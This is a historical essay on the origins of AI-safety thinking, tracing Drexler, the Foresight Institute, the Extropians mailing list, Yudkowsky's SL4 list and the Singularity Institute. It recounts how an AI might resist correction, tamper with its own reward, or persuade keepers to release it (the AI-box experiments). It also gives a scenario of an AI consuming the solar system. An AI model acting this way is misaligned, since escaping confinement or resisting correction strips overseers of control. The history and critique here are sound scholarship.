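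Drexler won the argument about fingers, since his 1981 paper had already proposed positioning molecules rather than single atoms. Smalley's last point was harder to answer. Drexler cited general principles, some computer modelling and his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), but no working example of the machinery he proposed. A year later, *The New Atlantis* (2004) argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him since he set out his ideas rigorously. That may have been true, but people who propose a new machine usually have the burden of proving that it can work.

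The evidence since then has counted against the original vision. Forty years after the book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. In 1996 Foresight announced a $250,000 prize for a working nanoscale robotic arm and computing device, and some twenty years later nobody had claimed it. When Drexler spoke to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), he described, among other devices, a printer made of biological molecules and working in solution, which is much closer to the wet chemistry Smalley knew. This was consistent with his principles, because he had always expected biology to provide the first steps.

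Smalley also complained that talk of disaster would frighten the public and endanger research funding. Drexler thought that false reassurance would cause a worse backlash. Smalley seems to have been right on the narrower question of how scientists would react. Foresight concedes in its history that gray goo was a major reason many scientists refused to take Drexler seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. The American government's nanotechnology programme adopted a much broader definition of the field, and Drexler's version was pushed aside.

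### Xanadu and Foresight as meeting places

People shared drafts of the book in person before it was published. Robin Hanson moved to California in 1984, having just finished graduate degrees in physics and the philosophy of science. There he fell in with the people working on Xanadu, a project to link all the world's documents by computer, which the writer Ted Nelson had begun long before the World Wide Web. Through them he met Drexler, who showed him an early draft. The group talked about AI, nanotechnology and cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

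Hanson later became an economist and argued at length with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance. His contact with the group is well documented, but he could easily have come to the subject without it, because he also worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA in those years.

The people working on Xanadu and nanotechnology shared ideas as well as friends. Drexler included a chapter on hypertext publishing in *Engines of Creation* because he thought that people facing dangerous technologies needed better ways to settle technical arguments. With linked documents, readers could see at once whether someone had refuted a claim. He also wanted "fact forums", court-like hearings on scientific disputes. In 1988 he and Mark Miller, a programmer on Xanadu, published a paper on running computer systems as markets. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Eric Drexler* lists the paper.

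Foresight regularly brought these people together. Its first conference, in Palo Alto in October 1989, was for researchers, and its 1992 conference was also open to entrepreneurs, students and investors. It then held annual gatherings for Senior Associates, members who had committed to five years of support. The May 1999 gathering was for 200 people, and the institute billed it partly as a "NanoSchmoozathon". At the gathering a year later, Yudkowsky and two supporters discussed starting what became the Singularity Institute.

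That same month Foresight launched a blog, Nanodot, whose first post announced a new version of Yudkowsky's paper on designing an AI that could rewrite its own source code. Peterson later advised the Singularity Institute, and she serves on the advisory board of its successor, according to the introduction to a podcast interview, *Foresight Institute's Christine Peterson*. Yudkowsky had been writing about the Singularity since 1996, so he did not get the idea from Foresight, but it gave him an audience and a chance to meet people who would help him found an organisation.

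### Drexler's return to AI

Drexler published little on AI safety for decades. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he recalled discussing the subject around 1990 with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write up his ideas. Drexler called the delay "decades of procrastination on something important". He also remarked that for years people could talk about advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that the reverse was now true.

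Drexler finally wrote the ideas up at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The first result, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), proposed a way to get safe access to superintelligent problem-solving. He suggested compressing an AI system so tightly that it would keep its general problem-solving ability but have no room for detailed knowledge of the human world. Like the sealed laboratory, this was a way to use something dangerous while buying time.

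Drexler's longer report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), questioned the usual picture of a superintelligence as a single agent with goals of its own. He thought people had imagined it this way because humans were the only intelligent systems they knew. By the late 2010s they could look at real AI systems, which came out of research and development and performed particular tasks, which he called services. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. This creates a feedback loop in which the whole technology improves faster and faster, without any one machine having the goal of improving itself. AI would eventually provide every service people want, including the development of new services.

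Drexler's favourite example was a translation system with complete knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives. It would be superintelligent, but it would only turn one string of characters into another, and he saw no reason to call it an agent. Some services, such as driving, do need agents, but those agents would have limited tasks and limited time. A planning system could also use a separate model trained to predict what people would object to. Drexler therefore worried less about AI systems seizing power than about what powerful people would do with them, a concern he already had in 1986.

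This differed considerably from the single self-improving mind that the Singularity Institute had worried about. In the discussion after the 2018 talk, someone asked whether a system that combined general learning with broad competence might be more useful, and so win out. Drexler replied that agents are useful, but that learning everything in the world is not one task with one measure of success. He admitted that a system trained to make as much money as possible, with free access to the internet and no checks, could lead to "some nasty scenarios". Somebody might want to build one, because it would be worth a great deal to its owner even if the rest of the economy had no use for it.

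The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Four years after the report, Drexler judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. The record looks more mixed. Companies do sell AI by the task, and AI does speed up AI research. But a single general model now does a wide range of work that Drexler expected to be divided among many systems, and companies increasingly run such models as agents.

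Drexler is no longer associated with Foresight, which has kept up its interest in AI. In 2010 it held a conference on how molecular manufacturing and human-level AI might advance each other. In 2025 and 2026 it offered grants for AI safety work and set up hubs, which it calls nodes, in San Francisco and Berlin to provide office space and computing power to people working on AI for science and safety. In November 2026 it listed a manager for the Berlin node and was hiring someone to run its computing programme. Its interim president was Christine Peterson, who had helped found it forty years earlier.

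## The Extropians mailing list

Keith Henson, a co-founder of the L5 Society, wrote for the second issue of Max More's magazine *Extropy*. Drexler contributed to it a few years later, and his collaborator Mark Miller gave it a two-part interview. The magazine therefore included people from both of the earlier groups, but most of the arguments about AI took place on the Extropians' email list.

More grew up in Bristol reading superhero comics, then discovered science fiction, libertarianism and life extension, which he thought were all about overcoming limits. According to *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's 1995 cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, he was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics organisation Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. They developed their ideas together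 and named them after "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy.

Reboil's online index *Extropy* lists 17 issues of the magazine between 1988 and 1996. The early issues covered love as a contract, psychedelics and the case against monogamy. Later ones had more on nanotechnology, digital cash and uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer).

More also wrote the Extropian Principles and kept revising them. The 1993 version had five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which free-market economists say arises without a planner. Optimism was almost a duty under these principles, so the group was an unlikely place for anyone to start worrying that technology would kill everybody. More told McClellan that environmentalists often deliberately exaggerated their visions of doom, and that private ownership of the oceans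 and the air would reduce pollution.

The group was small. *The Subculture*, a book chapter on the Extropians, describes its growth from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred by the time More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute. The institute's third founder was the futurist FM-2030, who had taken that name because he hoped to reach his hundredth birthday in 2030. He died in 2000. Members had their own handshake, which ended with the arms stretched upwards, and some came to events dressed as space colonists. In 1995 the institute had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the mailing list. The institute's office was upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted that the organization was just scraping by.

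Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists conferences in 1994, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001, and an online summit in 2004. When an article in 2000 described the Extropians as wealthy people who put massive sums into research, Hanson replied to the list, "If only it were true." The board closed the institute in 2006 because its mission was "essentially completed", according to an encyclopedia entry at doc.surf.

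### Who wrote on the list

*Extropy* came out about twice a year, while the list ran continuously. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable copy of the archive, reports 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 a day. They covered Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality, AI, politics and many other subjects. The list's successor, ExI-Chat, still exists.

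Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* gives the archive's span as 1996 to 2003, which leaves out the list's first five years. Members apparently expected posts from before 1998 to stay private, but anyone can now read those from 1996 and 1997.

Accounts of the list usually mention Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, but this is not evidence that they posted, since subscribers could just read the messages. The regular writers, most of them less well known at the time, included Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg and Hal Finney, a programmer who had helped develop the encryption software PGP. Wei Dai, who came from a list about cryptography, posted from 1997 to 2003. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* then traces him to Yudkowsky's SL4 list and later to LessWrong, so at least one person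 moved through three of the groups in this history in order.

### What they expected by now

In 1995 *Extropy* asked seven people when to expect advances such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. The seven were Drexler, Miller, More, FM-2030, the science fiction writer Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge of Alcor and Nick Szabo, who worked on digital money. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok scored the answers almost thirty years later and ranked Drexler last. Drexler had expected full molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a large part of the economy beyond the Earth by 2026, none of which has happened.

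Drexler had done better in 1986, when he expected a worldwide hypertext system within a decade. His method of exploratory engineering was never meant to predict dates, so the bad score reflects poorly on his sense of timing more than on the method. But readers who found the designs convincing could easily believe the dates too.

### Packaging the Singularity

On 30 November 1996 a member of the list wanted to identify and recruit the people who would be best at spreading the group's memes. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Extropian Form Letter*, made a more specific suggestion and asked for help outlining an article or pamphlet that any Extropian could write up and publish. It would introduce newcomers to the Singularity, because he thought this idea was smaller and easier to remember than the whole Extropian culture and would spread faster.

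His working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". The 15-point outline began with the claim that computers double in power every two *subjective* years. Subjective time matters once computers do the designing, because each doubling then makes the designers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long by the calendar. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and an endless series of them fits into four years.

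Finney replied the same evening with objections. He argued that engineers already used faster computers to design faster ones, so the feedback had begun and was producing ordinary exponential growth. People had predicted breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, but Finney thought there had been almost no progress. He also objected that nanotechnology required an assembler, which is very hard to build without already having one.

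Yudkowsky didn't want this discussion. "We are creating and packaging a meme", he answered, and the sole goal was for it to infect most of the human race as soon as possible. He said the possibility of doom would catch the reader's attention, and might be true. The letter should then calm the reader with the prospect of uploading, because "We don't want federal bans on nanotech". It should avoid the word "Extropian", since they were promoting the Singularity and not "the cult phenomenon". Making the Singularity a provisional meaning of life would connect it to beliefs people already held.

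Damien Sullivan, a member with a Caltech address, thought this was bad strategy as well as dishonest. He pointed out that the people most worth reaching were the most likely to examine the argument, and that one silly claim about computer power would make them distrust the rest. He also wasn't sure he wanted the idea to spread. He thought everyone would die if Nazi scientists set off the Singularity, whereas "nice" people might spare him or even upload him. His worry about who would reach the Singularity first is now a standard one in AI governance.

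Henson had used memetics in the 1980s to explain why people like him had joined the L5 Society, and he later co-wrote an article for *Extropy* on a memetic approach to "selling" cryonics. Yudkowsky wanted to use the same theory to recruit people. When someone objected that memetic engineering was just sales, Yudkowsky replied that it almost was, except that a meme is "a self-advertising product", whose designer can change the content as well as the presentation.

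The thread is good evidence that at least one member set out to recruit people, but not that he succeeded, and he was recruiting for the Singularity rather than for AI safety.

### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson started the most careful argument about AI on the list because, as he complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, conversations about the singularity rarely stuck to one topic long enough to examine it. Of the 34 people he invited to comment on Vinge's idea, 13 did. I. J. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler were invited but didn't comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the list.

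Hanson's own contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* challenged an assumption behind the intelligence explosion, that each improvement is no harder than the last. In Yudkowsky's series of doublings, if each doubling were also twice as hard as the one before, every doubling would take two years and there would be no explosion. Hanson thought difficulty usually rises because people make the easy improvements first. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up the growth in computing power, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder.

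Max More doubted the intelligence explosion for other reasons. He argued that very fast minds would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not made anyone much smarter.

Hanson also objected to Vinge's claim that people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity. He thought this had become an excuse to stop thinking. Finney used insects to argue something similar. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it is still safer avoiding large animals. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own.

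By 7 September Vinge had largely satisfied Hanson that he did not mean "unknowable" literally. Hanson then named timing as the central issue. Most thoughtful people would accept enormous change over a billion years, but Vinge expected it within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge argued by analogy that natural selection tests ideas by letting animals live or die, people test them much faster in their heads, and machines would test them faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and gave two counterexamples. Economic growth had increased greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become enormously faster over a century without much effect on growth.

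The first counterexample shows that growth can accelerate for other reasons, which Vinge could accept. The second is weaker than it looks because the computers of 1998 were tools for human researchers, while Vinge was writing about machines that would replace those researchers.

Yudkowsky thought that trading analogies would never settle anything, and that it was more useful to ask how a particular "seed AI", a program designed to improve its own code, would develop. This was fair, but he had only a design on paper, and he admitted that he knew no better way to argue than to offer a collection of reasonable assumptions and show that they led to a singularity. Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his own claims, and thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for them. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy, and that a coherent analysis counted no matter who supplied it. The two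 men had much the same argument again on a blog ten years later.

Finney then raised the more basic question of what "better" means when each machine designs a better one. IQ tests might work as a measure at first, but the machines would soon be too clever for them. "How can I judge an intelligence which is greater than my own?" Finney wrote. Safety researchers now study this problem as scalable oversight. He also pointed out that the goals might drift, because each new machine would be a new individual that its makers understood poorly. For example, one machine with a hobby could turn all its successors towards the superhuman equivalent of inventing anagrams. And if intelligence is mostly a search through possible solutions, ten times the computing power might bring only a modest improvement.

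On 16 September Hanson forwarded a reply in which Vinge sorted the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity. AI forecasters still use the first two terms for a sudden and a gradual transition. Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff starting in widely distributed computer systems. He ranked no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He was therefore less confident that a singularity would happen than his 1993 essay suggests.

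### Enthusiasm and worry

Members discussed the possibility that AI would kill people. On 8 September 1998 Yudkowsky reduced the question to whether superintelligences would need the atoms people are made of, whether they would value people, and whether they would force people to upgrade. If they needed the atoms and didn't value the people, he wrote, "we're dead". He said there were excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and that the arguments changed from month to month.

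Yudkowsky opened his written comment for Hanson with a warning that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is truly good, so if it exterminated them, it would have reasons they would accept if they were clever enough. His argument depends on there being a moral truth that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find and act on. He admitted that if morality has no such basis, he could be "suicidally wrong".

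Yudkowsky also noticed that an order such as "serve humans" could go wrong if the machine came to understand "humans" or "serve" differently. He concluded that nobody should give an AI arbitrary goals, or try to control it except with truthful logic. Many safety researchers would instead take the problem as a reason to work harder on giving machines the right goals.

Bostrom's comment was closer to what AI safety researchers came to believe. He called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier purpose. He argued that a superintelligence could, without contradiction, want only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought it would have its creators' values unless they made a serious error, and he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build the park-bench machine on purpose. The comment contains most of the later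 argument that intelligence and goals are independent, but Bostrom treated building such a machine by accident as a fairly remote possibility.

Other members worried about singularity scenarios in which the first owner of a superintelligence gained unlimited control over everyone else. Sandberg thought this unlikely, because rival groups, earlier research and prototypes would exist by then, and even the United States had failed to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Vinge was more worried, and named a hard takeoff during an arms race as one of the few developments that might end in extinction. He also admitted that Yudkowsky's comment stirred him, and said this was a reason to be careful, since many successful ideologies have held that something is both good and inevitable.

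It is harder to say how common such worries were, since a proper count would mean sorting through all 130,000 messages. Two of the 15 points in Yudkowsky's 1996 outline concerned disaster, and one of those was gray goo. Reboil's index lists well over a hundred articles and reviews in *Extropy*, including a seven-part series on neural networks and related computing, but no title mentions danger from AI. Titles are a crude measure, and the magazine stopped before the 1998 discussion. Still, this rough evidence fits the impression that the members mostly wanted AI to arrive and that the danger was an occasional topic, often raised by people who also wanted AI.

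### What came out of the list

A summary of Evans (2023) in *Extropia's Children Redux* traces rationalism, cryptocurrency, effective altruism and modern AI philosophy to the Extropians mailing list. The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers*, a podcast episode from November 2025, goes further and says the whole story, from ChatGPT to AI risk, descends from the Extropians.

The podcast's version is too strong. Good and Vinge had both published the central argument without help from the Extropians, and ChatGPT came out of decades of research on neural networks by people who mostly had no connection to them. On AI safety in particular, the list can't have been the original source for Yudkowsky or Hanson, because Yudkowsky's interest came from reading Vinge and Hanson's went back to the 1980s.

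The list gave its members people to argue with. Yudkowsky was a teenager without a degree when he began posting, and within two years he was arguing about self-improving machines with Hanson, Finney, Bostrom and, through Hanson, Vinge. No university department would have offered him that opportunity. Years of such arguments plausibly sharpened his ideas and made him easier to take seriously, but nobody can say whether he would have found equally good critics elsewhere.

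The great majority of the list's 2,000 authors did not go on to work on AI risk. Even if 20 of them had, that would be 1%, and fewer cases are well documented. Members were more involved in cryonics. McClellan reported that many had come to the group through it, including Regina Pancake, a maker of film and television props who signed up to be frozen after a car crash. Max More later ran the cryonics organization Alcor. People and ideas moved in both directions between cryonics and the Extropians, and the Extropians did not start cryonics.

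Digital money is the better comparison because the magazine covered it directly. Finney wrote about protecting privacy with electronic cash, and one issue in 1995 had three articles on digital or private money. Szabo described smart contracts, agreements that computers carry out automatically, in the next issue and again at the 2001 conference. In one of his examples, the key to a car sold on credit stops working if the buyer misses a payment. CryptoCoinsNews calls this a clear precursor of Ethereum, a later cryptocurrency network, and mentions rumours that Finney, Szabo or Dai invented Bitcoin. Based on what they published, the Extropians have at least as good a claim to be forerunners of cryptocurrency as of AI safety.

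### The same people in 2026

In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer married to More, met online to debate AI. Peter Voss, who had written for the last issue of *Extropy*, introduced them. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reviews the recording from an openly pro-AI position.

Yudkowsky had changed his mind more than anyone. He now believes that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die, because nobody understands what goes on inside the systems. He thinks an AI could kill people without hating them, just because it had another use for their atoms, a possibility he had raised in 1998. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules, and he would count it as a success if humanity survived, even if that meant a conventional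 war.

More emphasised the danger of *not* building advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might help. Yudkowsky demanded near-perfect safety, while the other side of the debate preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards and wanted defences against particular dangers, such as vaccines against engineered diseases. This is close to Drexler's position in 1986. More also seems to have kept his old doubts about a sudden explosion, judging by the titles of two essays he published in *Extropic Thoughts* in 2025, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

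More's argument about ageing holds only if people are likely to survive the AI. If Yudkowsky is right about the odds, building it quickly would save nobody. But if the risk is small and safety work during a delay would barely reduce it, a great many people would die during a long delay whom the AI could have saved. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely disaster is and how much a delay would help. Vita-More told the others "We're not aligned," and knowing each other for decades has not brought them closer to agreement.

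## Eliezer Yudkowsky, the SL4 list and the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, read a lot of science fiction as a child. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, a collection of science columns by Jerry Pournelle, the novelist who had brought Keith Henson to the Kansas City convention and later helped run the L5 Society. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls the book a major childhood influence and remembers it as a reply to people who said the Earth was running out of resources, including the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*. The L5 Society had grown out of the same argument. Yudkowsky encountered its side through Pournelle's book in the late 1980s, around the time the society was merging into another group.

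At 11 Yudkowsky read *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, the journalist Ed Regis's book about people with enormous plans, including Henson, Drexler and Moravec. It introduced him to nanotechnology and AI as real possibilities. He then read Vernor Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. On page 47 Vinge described how extrapolating from existing technology had led him to the idea of the singularity. Yudkowsky later recalled thinking "Yep. He's right", and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

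Two of these three books came from the L5 circle or described it. But Vinge's had the decisive influence, and a boy who read that much science fiction would probably have found Vinge anyway.

Pournelle's book convinced Yudkowsky that the good guys were the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards, and that the other side was the kind of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. He particularly disliked anyone who took the middle position that technology has risks as well as benefits, and assumed they wanted either applause or regulation. These views left him poorly prepared to notice that a technology might kill everyone. He doesn't blame Pournelle, who often warned that a carelessly sealed pressure suit is fatal in space. The young Yudkowsky ignored the warning because main characters in novels rarely died halfway through.

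### The shock levels

In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of "future shock", which ranked people by how much of the future they could consider calmly. The writer Alvin Toffler had popularized the term for the distress that too much change causes.

| Level | What people at this level take calmly | Who they typically are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
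| 1 | Virtual reality, living to 100, the frontier of current technology | Scientists, programmers, people who buy new gadgets first |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | The average science fiction fan |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond human ones, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

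Yudkowsky advised introducing people to ideas no more than one level above their own. Someone still nervous about virtual reality could hear about medical immortality, but nanotechnology would frighten them. The scale put science fiction fans, Extropians and Singularitarians on successive levels, so it also showed where he expected to find converts.

The Foresight Institute, where Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate, recommended the scale on its blog. The post, *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, calls such a scale "a key tool of memetic engineering" and says that careful wording can move people up it, for example by making the memes at level 4 friendlier to newcomers. It also says that it doesn't endorse any level as correct.

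People soon used the scale to rank one another by how exotic their interests were. In October 2000 one member of the Extropians list suggested that both New Agers and Extropians would score high. Yudkowsky replied that the scale was meant to measure what no longer shocks a person. By that standard, he wrote, New Agers were at about minus 3, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids". He admitted that nearly everyone else used it to describe what fascinated people, and thought he should probably revise the document to match.

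A former Singularitarian raised a bigger problem in the comments on *Shock Levels Are Point Estimates*, a later LessWrong post. People can be comfortable discussing a wild scenario without believing in it, and those who think that moving up the scale makes someone more correct are the ones already at the top. Hal Finney had discussed everything in Yudkowsky's 1996 outline without showing shock, and he still thought much of it was wrong. The scale has no separate place for someone like him, so a recruiter who relied on it could easily mistake disagreement for fright.

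### From a mailing list to an institute

Before SL4, Yudkowsky announced a mailing list in April 1999 for Singularitarians, people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. His charter for it, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), names the Extropians list as its parent and repeats three complaints about that list: members rarely discussed what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and there were too many bad posts.

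Yudkowsky himself approved each new member of the first group organised specifically around building superintelligence, and he particularly wanted "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers". He wrote that admission standards would depend on supply and demand. Singularitarians already had plenty of brains and very little money, so he would admit any millionaire who thought they "might" be interested. The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable, which ruled out debating whether building superintelligence was a good idea, and it referred anyone who wanted to discuss these subjects back to the Extropians.

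Yudkowsky had already started a long technical document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, because he thought Max More's comments in the 1998 discussion of Vinge underestimated how different an AI would be from a person. This is one of the few cases in which a particular argument among Extropians led directly to a piece of work on AI. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) relied on the document for what he called a series of educated guesses.

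Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, then set out how to get there:

- Volunteers would develop a basic AI architecture as open-source software, which anyone can read and improve.
- Companies would use it to write and debug programs more cheaply. Computing accounted for half of American capital spending at the time, so he expected a whole industry to grow around it.
- With these tools, programmers would build a seed AI, less intelligent than a person at first.
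- A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and the final project.

Yudkowsky's best existing example of a seed AI was EURISKO, a program Drexler had also cited in 1986. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005.

The plan also had a section on memes, which called for "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" and for politicians who left the project alone. Science fiction fans and readers of the technology magazine *Wired* would get a milder version of the message than programmers and internet millionaires. If the law became too inconvenient, the programmers could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Yudkowsky correctly expected most of the money to come eventually from a few large donors.

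In May 2000, at the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates gathering, Yudkowsky discussed starting the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel. They founded it that July, and Yudkowsky began full-time research there at 20. He soon marked much of the plan as obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had expected, so the institute planned to have a private team develop it instead of using open source.

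### Why the institute first wanted to build superintelligence

The more urgent of Yudkowsky's two main reasons was nanotechnology. He recalls a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether molecular weapons would be easy to defend against. Some of his fellow technophiles spoke of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attackers had held the advantage since 1945, and that people could not even secure computer networks, even though they could observe and control every bit. He says that by the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at risk.

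He may have the date slightly wrong. His 1996 outline already included gray goo, so perhaps he used extinction as a selling point before he took it seriously.

The discovery hardly changed his plans. He still intended to build AI as fast as possible, but now he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology. In the 1999 plan, he defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as anything that sterilised the Earth. He thought AI was the best way to succeed and nanotechnology the most likely cause of failure. The argument works only if nanotechnology was close, nobody could stop it and the AI itself would be safe.

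His other reason, which was supposed to guarantee safety, was the belief he had defended in Hanson's 1998 discussion that a superintelligence would discover what is truly good and act on it. It rested on a kind of wager. If nothing really matters, no choice can be a mistake, so people can ignore that possibility and build the machine. The wager was no answer to Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal was park benches.

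The deadlines of 2005 and 2010 passed without nanotechnological weapons or a superintelligence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against giving his estimates special weight, presenting evidence that he made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career and has not obviously learned from the mistakes. The criticism is fair for the 1999 plan, which depended heavily on dates. It is a good reason not to defer to him, but it doesn't settle whether his later argument about AI is sound.

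### How he came to see AI as dangerous by default

*Raised in Technophilia* belongs to a series of autobiographical posts from 2008 in which Yudkowsky explains how he gradually gave up the plan. Around 2000 he began working out how to give an AI a morality, in case there was no moral truth for it to find. He still thought there probably was one, so he did not have to admit that he had been wrong. He writes that his reasons for starting hardly mattered, because he was now spending all his time on the technical problem and kept learning things that did not fit his old view.

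The first large result was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document on designing an AI that would stay benevolent while rewriting itself. It covered several ways such a design could fail. An AI might tamper with its own measure of success and ignore the world, a failure now called wireheading. A minor goal might grow until it displaced the main one.

One proposed remedy was for the AI to treat its stated goals as an imperfect description of what its programmers meant. It would then treat their corrections as useful information, whereas an AI that took its original goals as final would have a reason to resist correction. Researchers have since worked on similar ideas under other names.

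*Creating Friendly AI* opens with endorsements from Eric Drexler and Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Webmind. Drexler wrote that the institute had begun to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future.

Yudkowsky dates the final break to late 2002, when he asked what his 1997 AI proposals would have done if they had worked. He stopped thinking of a superintelligence as a very wise person and began to think of it as a process that pushes the world towards whatever its goals specify. The great majority of possible goals, on this view, leave no room for people. An AI is therefore dangerous unless its builders have specified its goals correctly, and good intentions do not help much. Yudkowsky now tells visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

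In an argument with Goertzel, Yudkowsky gave an example of how this could go wrong without anyone noticing. An AI tells its programmer that it can design a far better antibiotic if it is allowed to experiment with making proteins. Sales of the antibiotic would pay for more inventions. A year later, the AI has turned the whole solar system into computing material.

The story of Yudkowsky's conversion comes mainly from his own account, written years later in a series meant to teach better reasoning, so it may be tidier than the events were. But documents from the time support its outline, from his allegiance to the Singularity in 1998 to his warnings a few years later. They also suggest that the Extropians and Foresight recruited him to AI safety indirectly. They helped him find the people who started an institute to build superintelligence, and he became convinced of the danger while working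 there on how to build it. Without that support he might have kept his old opinions for longer.

The institute still intended to build an AI, but only once it knew how to make one safe. Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky and a few collaborators worked on problems such as how a program can reason about changing itself and still trust the result. They published almost none of this work, partly because they feared it would help others build AI sooner.

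Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to this strategy in comments on Yudkowsky's posts. He thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design for an AI would miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would probably not be first. Yudkowsky replied that there was no point in building AI sooner without knowing that the plan would lead to a good outcome. Legg was right that companies would build powerful systems before anyone had a complete theory of safety, but that does not make it safe to build them.

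In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel accepted that advanced AI might be an existential risk but rejected the much stronger claim that an AI without a provably safe design would almost certainly be disastrous. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for this claim, so he had to piece one together himself. The institute was by then ten years old and prided itself on careful reasoning, so the gap was embarrassing.

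### What people discussed on SL4

Yudkowsky set up SL4 around the time he founded the institute, and named it after the top level of his scale. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, his February 2002 announcement of the list's first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one. Moderators kept members on advanced subjects. The Extropy Institute lent its server for the chat. According to SL4's later page about its chat room, the people there overlapped considerably with those in the Extropian and immortalist rooms. The page gave meeting times in "Singularity Standard Time", the time in Atlanta, Georgia.

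The most famous episode tested Vinge's claim that a confined superintelligence would talk its way out. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI in two text conversations, each with a volunteer who was sure he would never release one. The volunteer had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse for any reason. Both volunteers let him out. Yudkowsky never published the transcripts. He tried three more times for higher stakes, winning once and losing twice. Another list member, Justin Corwin, ran similar experiments and published part of a transcript. A handful of unpublished conversations between people can't show what a machine would do, but they undermined the claim that nobody would ever open the box.

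Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in 2003 that the institute ignored the political process. Yudkowsky, who had written that he expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable, answered the criticism on SL4 and on another list about AI. Hibbard saw three choices: prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it and regulate it. He preferred the third and thought the institute and most members of SL4 supported the second. Yudkowsky now wants a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so he has moved from the second choice to the first.

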